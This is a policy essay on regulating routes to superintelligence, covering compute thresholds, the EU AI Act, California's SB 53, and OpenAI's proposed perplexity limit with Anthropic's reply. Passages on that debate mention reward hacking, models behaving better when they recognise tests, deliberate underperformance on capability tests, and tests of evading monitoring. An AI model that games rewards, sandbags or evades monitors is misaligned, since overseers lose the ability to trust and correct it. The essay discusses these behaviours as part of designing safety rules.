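The benefits might also go to only a few people. Vinge feared in 1993 that amplifying individuals would create a sinister elite, because humans evolved to treat competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from scratch might be more benign, whereas Eth thinks a human starting point makes a mind safer. Benson-Tilsen worries that the first enhanced people could form a close community whose members all make the same mistakes, and that everyone else might trust them too much. His preferred remedy is to give everyone access, which he thinks would help the majority restrain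 people who do dangerous things. But new medical technologies usually start out expensive, so a small elite could exist for some years even if access later became universal.

These effects, good and bad, would take a long time to appear if they depend on genetic enhancement. A commenter on *New cause area*, a post seeking donations for human amplification, objects that AGI may arrive before enhanced children are old enough to do research. *FAQ*, a defence of the same technology, accepts that it is almost useless if AGI comes within 15 years, but argues that nobody should be confident that AGI will come so soon.

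The *New cause area* post replies that even if AGI is more likely than not within 15 years, having greatly enhanced people in 40 years instead of 50 might reduce the risk of catastrophe by about a percentage point. This is plausible if the median arrival time for AGI is 15 years. With a constant hazard rate, AGI would have about a 6% chance of first arriving between 40 and 50 years from now, which is when the earlier start would help. With a median of five years, that chance falls to 0.3%, so the benefit can't be close to a percentage point.

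The delay also removes most of the harm, because enhanced children can't speed up AGI if it is built before they leave school. A smaller danger could come earlier, because a government that saw a rival starting a large enhancement programme might hurry its own AI research to keep up.

The case for human amplification therefore depends on a very long pause in AI development, or on a faster method that works in adults. The AI Futures Project's proposed delay would be too short, since a child born in 2027 would be only thirteen in 2040. Emulation could benefit more from a delay of that length if companies had already reached AGI and governments let scientists use it to study the brain. So a funder who expects a pause of about ten years just short of superintelligence has more reason to prepare for emulation than to pay for genetic enhancement. If the pause might last fifty years, genetic enhancement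 becomes a serious option, with time to find out whether it is safe.

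## Choosing rules for each route or one rule for all

A government that wants to slow one route to superintelligence or prepare for another needs rules that apply to that route. Most existing rules cover a single technology. Legislators wrote them to prevent biased hiring software, unsafe implants or inherited genetic damage. Hardly any mention superintelligence, so the government has to work out which ones would apply to it.

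### The rules in force

| Route | Rule | What triggers it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence | EU AI Act, amended in July 2026 | Training compute above 10²⁵ operations, or an intended use on a list of high-risk ones | Makes developers of the largest models test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents; sets separate duties for high-risk uses |
| Machine intelligence | California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million | Makes developers publish safety information and report serious incidents |
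| Genetic enhancement, by editing | Europe's Oviedo Convention; a clause in US budget laws | A heritable change to the genome | The treaty forbids such changes in the countries that ratified it; the US clause stops the drug regulator from considering trials |
| Genetic enhancement, by embryo scoring | UK fertility law; no specific US federal law | In the UK, any genetic test on an embryo | The UK allows tests only for conditions its regulator has approved; US companies can sell scores without federal approval |
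| Brain-computer interfaces | US and EU medical device laws | Intended use | Make companies get permission for trials and show that a device is safe before selling it |
| Brain-computer interfaces | UNESCO's 2025 recommendation on neurotechnology | Any technology that reads or alters the nervous system | Advises governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, but binds nobody |
| Whole brain emulation | None specific | – | – |
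| Collective route | None specific | – | – |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. The 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law.

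No law in the table mentions emulations. The closest text is a 2019 recommendation, also non-binding, from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It defines neurotechnology to include devices that "emulate" the nervous system. Laws on human tissue generally require consent before anyone uses a dead person's brain for research, so donors would at least have a say in the scan. But EU data protection law doesn't cover the dead. Scanning destroys the brain, so the donor would lose that protection just as a company obtained the most complete record of a person ever made.

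Groups of AI agents are subject to the rules for the models they run on and the jobs they do, but no rules apply to the group as a whole.

### What a trigger measures

A regulator can seldom measure danger directly, so each rule uses something easier to observe.

Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, which gives everyone time to prepare. They can do this without settling whether a model is "really" intelligent. However, compute is a proxy for capability, and the relationship between the two keeps changing.

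Intended use depends on what the maker says a product is for. A company that sells an implant to restore speech is making a medical claim, so device regulators in both the US and the EU examine the implant. US law also covers devices meant to affect "any function of the body", which would presumably include an implant that sharpens a healthy person's memory. EU law mostly requires a medical purpose. It also covers a short list of products without one, including stimulators that send electric currents or magnetic fields through the skull, but the list doesn't seem to include non-medical implants that only read signals.

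Embryo scores show how much a company's claims about its product can matter. A company that says its score predicts intelligence isn't claiming to treat or diagnose anything. The body that objected to Nucleus's advertising was an advertising watchdog, which can recommend changes but cannot withdraw a product.

A rule triggered by heritable genetic changes is clear but poorly suited to regulating superintelligence. It would apply to editing a single gene to prevent a disease, but not necessarily to ten rounds of embryo selection, which might change a child far more and need not involve any editing. British law would still prevent repeated selection, because the method needs eggs and sperm grown in a laboratory and clinics there may use only eggs from ovaries and sperm from testes. The US clause refers to embryos "intentionally created or modified to include a heritable genetic modification",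 and lawyers could dispute whether that includes an unedited embryo from a tenth round of selection.

### How a compute threshold can miss

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, and many used far fewer. Some of them advanced the frontier. California's law uses 10²⁶ operations as its threshold for frontier models, so it excludes most of these models, although its drafters chose that threshold to capture the frontier.

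The comparison is fair, because California counts reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning as well as the first stage of training. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), an Anthropic researcher clarified that the company's figure includes them too. A commenter there points out that "most" means the largest models, such as Fable and Mythos, may have used more. If so, the law still covers Anthropic and its strongest models, and the damage is smaller than it first looks. But the damage will grow as algorithms improve. If they improve threefold a year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁵ in about two years, or in about 15 months if they improve sixfold a year.

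The obvious fix is a lower threshold. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a proposed US threshold of 10²⁵ operations would burden smaller developers and help their richer rivals. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he based this objection on the threshold being about 100 times lower than the 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. Kaplan's figures weaken that comparison, since models near the frontier evidently need fewer than 10²⁶ operations. The worry about small developers is still reasonable, and lawmakers could address much of it by exempting companies below a certain revenue.

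But a revenue exemption also weakens over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual drop, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years, which a firm exempt from California's stricter duties could easily afford.

Lower thresholds also make enforcement harder. Suppose a chip peaks at 10¹⁵ operations a second and achieves 40% of that in practice (an assumed figure). At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations then takes about 32,000 chips for three months and costs roughly $140 million. A run of 10²⁵ takes 3,200 chips for the same period and costs $14 million. Inspectors can find the larger cluster fairly easily, but many organisations could own the smaller one. This is why backslashN considers Kaplan's disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring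 chips. Such agreements would slow the monitored companies, but any gain in safety depends on unmonitored clusters being too small to matter.

Compute still works well as a trigger for deciding whom to question first, and the EU uses it roughly that way. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses "systemic risk", but the developer can contest this. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if other evidence warrants it.

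### Ten thousand small agents

A company could train a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the EU's threshold, and run 10,000 copies as a single research group. California's law wouldn't apply. The EU's basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation, would apply if the company sold the model, but the stricter ones wouldn't. The number of copies would make no difference, because training compute counts only once.

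The Commission could still designate the model. Its criteria include autonomy, access to tools and "scalability", which a group of 10,000 would seem to satisfy. But someone would first have to notice the group, and a company that used it only in-house would have little reason to disclose it.

The problem would be even harder if the company rented its agents from three developers, because each developer could test its own model honestly and still miss what the group can do. California comes closest to covering this. Its largest developers must assess catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally and could include groups in that assessment, but a customer who assembles a group has no such duty.

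Lawmakers could fix much of this by placing a duty on whoever operates a group of agents above some size, measured by the compute it uses while running. Ordinary businesses would reasonably object that thousands of agents answering customers' emails are not equivalent to a research institute. High compute use is therefore a better reason to ask what a group does than to restrict it.

### An implant linked to a frontier model

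When a brain implant is connected to a frontier model, the problem is that two regulators would each cover part of the system. In the United States, device reviewers would examine the surgery, the electrodes and the software that decodes the signals. The model would come under California's law if its training compute were high enough. Suppose a paralysed woman uses the implant to talk to the model, and over the following year the model starts finishing her thoughts before she has settled on them. Device reviewers would have checked that the decoder reports what she intends, and the developer would have checked that the model doesn't help people build weapons, but it isn't clear who should check whether her decisions are still her own.

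A company could widen this gap by defining the device narrowly. If the implant only produces text, as a keyboard does, the model that receives the text is a separate product with no medical purpose. If the company includes the model in the device, it faces a different problem, because regulators approve particular versions of software and developers replace their models every few months. US law lets a manufacturer get advance approval for a plan of changes, but that works better for a decoder that improves gradually than for a new model with abilities nobody predicted.

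One European rule, in the AI Act, addresses the combination. It bans systems that use subliminal or deliberately manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm, and the Act's preamble mentions that "machine-brain interfaces" could make such manipulation easier. The ban would help in flagrant cases, but it would do little if a well-meant system slowly made users less independent and they enjoyed it.

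For superintelligence, the existing split is probably good enough for now, because most of the added intelligence would come from the model. A rule that covers every use of the model would cover its use with an implant, though the implant still needs separate scrutiny to protect the patient.

### A partial brain emulation

Suppose a company scans some of the language regions of a donated human brain, fits a model to the scan, then trains the model to do office work. If the fitting and training used 2,000 chips for a month (an invented figure), they would require about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, a fifth of the EU's threshold.

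California's law would not cover the product even if the company used a hundred times as much compute, because the law applies only to models trained on "a broad data set" and this one got most of its structure from microscopy. The EU's definition of an AI system is wider and covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs. The product probably does this, so the EU's rules for high-risk uses would apply if the company sold it to screen job applicants. An exemption for scientific research might cover the years before any sale.

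Running an emulation could use far more compute than building one. At the same 40% efficiency, the 20,000 chips that a full human emulation might need could perform 10²⁶ operations about every five months. Compute thresholds exclude these operations because they cover only training.

None of these laws protects the emulation itself either. European rules on animal experiments cover living vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses, but not software. Whether an emulated fragment of a brain could suffer is a question for another field, but a company would currently be free to decide it without outside review.

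Each case falls outside a rule because the rule depended on how a technology worked, and the technology then changed or was combined with another. This is the main argument for a rule based on what a system can do.

### OpenAI's limit and its measure

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on 30 November 2026, proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Before passing each limit, developers would have to show that sufficient safeguards were in place, and the first test would be whether people can monitor the system. The statement sets no numerical limits, but it names perplexity as the main measure, to be used alongside other evaluations.

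Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A developer takes text that the model hasn't seen, records the probability $p$ that it gave to each word or word fragment that actually came next, and averages:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

$L$ is the log-perplexity, or loss, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model's average uncertainty is the same as for a choice between two equally likely continuations.

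OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, had made the case for this measure eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. On text from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to settle open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* adds that OpenAI doesn't know what those abilities will be and may not be testing for them.

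A limit on perplexity fixes a defect of compute thresholds, which developers can stay under by using more efficient methods. If a new method produces a better predictor with a tenth of the compute, the loss still falls and the developer still reaches the limit.

A limit of this kind might also apply very soon. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the testing organisation METR, find that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate, but under five months at the new one. Developers who had already agreed on a limit could act in that time, while a legislature couldn't do much.

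### Kaplan's reply

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool and shares Anthropic's own figures in return, but he doubts that loss can be the basis for a limit. Loss depends only on the first stage of training. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for solving problems and completing tasks. This can make the model far more capable without improving its predictions of raw text. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on the reply, gives the figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from a version of the Epoch index that Anthropic uses internally.

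| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. If this scale matches Epoch's, those 12 points are about ten months of progress at the recent pace.

Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, for example by training less on text that resembles the test. A limit on the first stage could push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score rather than do the task. Among Anthropic's recent models, the larger ones showed less misaligned behaviour in automated tests, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. If that pattern reflects how the models behave outside tests, a limit that favours small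 predictors with heavy reinforcement learning would favour models that behave worse. Kaplan cautions that larger models are better at recognising tests, so they may only appear to behave better.

Pachocki concedes part of this. According to The Vanguard USA, he acknowledges in the proposal that step-by-step reasoning raises capability without lowering perplexity, and that developers use different test data. This is presumably why both OpenAI texts mention other measurements.

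Kaplan would use several measures instead of a single threshold. He would combine capability tests on finished models, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, records of how much AI speeds up research, outside auditors based at the company, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build its successor. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants federal law to require several similar measures. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) lists risk assessments before each new training run and before internal use, mandatory testing, and outside assessors with the same access as employees.

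Kaplan's objection to loss as the only measure seems decisive. But a model that recognises a test on finished models can underperform on purpose, and would find this much harder when a developer measures loss from the probabilities it gives to ordinary text. Developers can game the loss, so regulators have good reason to want both measures. The delay before a new model works on its successor may matter most, because it targets recursive improvement directly and doesn't require anyone to agree on what intelligence is.

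### Whether a capability limit reaches the other routes

A perplexity limit covers software that predicts text. An emulated person would predict computer code about as badly as the original did, so the limit would allow the emulation even if 60,000 copies were running at five times human speed. Grouping agents wouldn't change the result either, because each has the same loss as the model they share. The limit wouldn't apply to genetic enhancement, and would apply to implants only if a language model did the thinking behind them.

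OpenAI's wider principle, a limit relative to people, could in theory cover anything. However, OpenAI would let the limits rise "as human capabilities grow", so enhancing people would loosen the limit on machines. Genetic enhancement is too slow for this to matter soon, but AI assistance is not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person scores 100 and the limit is twice what a person can do. An AI at the limit of 200 helps people reach 150. If that counts as human capability, the limit rises to 300, a better AI lifts people to 220, and the limit rises again, so it restricts AI very little. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem in their own test by giving the human experts only the technology of 2010, and a law would need a similar baseline.

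Developers facing a limit would probably turn first to the closest alternatives. A cap on loss encourages reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and larger groups of agents, all of which use the same staff and chips. Developers might turn next to brain-inspired designs, if these offered more ability at the same loss. Genetic enhancement and emulation would gain little from a cap that lasted a few years, because neither enhanced children nor an emulated mouse brain could give a company a return before 2030. Investors would have a reason to consider those two routes only if people expected the cap to last for decades.

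So a limit on one measure mostly shifts effort to other ways of improving machine intelligence. To prevent that, regulators would have to test the whole working system, including its reasoning time, tools and copies. Such a test could also cover emulations and groups of agents, and regulators wouldn't have to decide whether a partial emulation is a brain or a program.

A single limit on intelligence can't sensibly cover people. A government can tell a company to switch off a model or withhold it, but it can't do that to a person who turns out to be cleverer than the limit allows. The limit would also apply too late. Parents and clinics make the key decision when they choose an embryo, but nobody could measure the result for more than a decade, and by then regulators would be dealing with a person who has rights. Rules on genetic enhancement therefore have to apply to the procedure, before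 anyone knows what it will produce. Implants fall in between, since a surgeon can remove one or a company can disconnect it, but a patient who has relied on it for years may be badly harmed by the loss.

The best arrangement is probably one capability-based rule for everything that runs on computers, with training compute and training loss as early warnings, and separate rules for procedures on living people and embryos. A separate set of rules for each of the five routes would leave gaps, and a single rule for all of them would either miss the biological routes or regulate people as if they were products.

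### A sign and a response for each route

Sarma and colleagues compare AI forecasting to military planning. Planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible, would have grave consequences, and takes a long time to prepare for. Sarma and colleagues advise using AI forecasts in the same way, as a source of scenarios. Each scenario then needs an observable sign that would trigger action and a response that is ready to carry out.

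| Route | Sign | Prepared response |
|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence | An AI takes a research idea from first question to a working improvement in its successor, with no person choosing the steps | Outside assessors already working inside the company, and an agreed delay before the successor does research |
| Whole brain emulation | An emulated fly or fish learns over several days as a living one does | A draft licensing law for running mammal and human emulations, covering donors' consent and the number of copies |
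| Genetic enhancement | Several healthy monkeys grow up from laboratory-made eggs or sperm | A decision on whether clinics may repeat selection over several generations, and a register to follow any children |
| Brain-computer interfaces | Healthy people with an implant solve problems better than people who use the same AI on a screen | A joint review by the device regulator and whoever tests frontier models |
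| Collective route | A group's advantage over a single agent with the same budget keeps growing up to 10,000 agents | A duty on the operator to register the group and test it as one system |

Sarma and colleagues advise against trip wires, meaning responses that take effect automatically when a sign appears. AI has passed professional exams and saturated one benchmark after another, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People argue about what a milestone means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Their caution is sensible, but a sign with no consequences is easy to ignore. One compromise would be to require a named official to decide within, say, 60 days of the sign appearing whether to use the prepared response, and to publish the reasons.

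They also distinguish security measures from help for workers. Security measures should begin when a dangerous capability first exists, because waiting until it reaches the market may be too late. For emulation, that means acting when a laboratory first produces a convincing emulation of a mammal. Help for workers can wait until the effects on jobs are measurable, provided that governments have already set up the systems to deliver it.

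### The cost of watching unlikely routes

Preparing for speculative scenarios takes resources from present problems. Sarma and colleagues add that premature rules can favour large companies over small ones and discourage research without anyone knowing what was lost. They also note that the usual argument for precaution, that being unprepared is worse than being overprepared, can justify almost any spending if taken far enough. For example, it could easily be used to justify an Office of Brain Emulation.

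Monitoring a route takes little staff time, however. In an invented example, an agency has ten analysts who each work 46 weeks a year, and one of them spends two weeks a year on each of emulation, genetics and implants. That takes six of the team's 460 working weeks, or 1.3%. Legislative time is scarcer. If a parliament can pass only one law on advanced technology in a session, that law should not be about emulations while nobody has a duty to test a group of 10,000 AI agents.

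How much preparation a route deserves depends on its warning time as well as its probability. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the duties for general-purpose models began more than four years later. Governments would have at least twenty years between the first births of enhanced children and any effect on the pace of research. With emulation, they might have a year or less once AGI exists, so a law that nobody had drafted beforehand would come far too late. A few lawyers could write a draft in a few months. On these grounds, emulation deserves more preparation than genetic enhancement, even if a forecaster thinks both are very unlikely to come first. The reason to act early on genetic enhancement is to keep the children safe.

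Paying attention to a route can also change how it develops. Sarma and colleagues point out that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, and that chipmakers turned Moore's law from an observation into a schedule. If a government announced a national plan for emulation, it might persuade investors that emulation was close and rival governments that they were behind. Analysts could avoid most of this risk by keeping a watch list and a draft law without a public launch.
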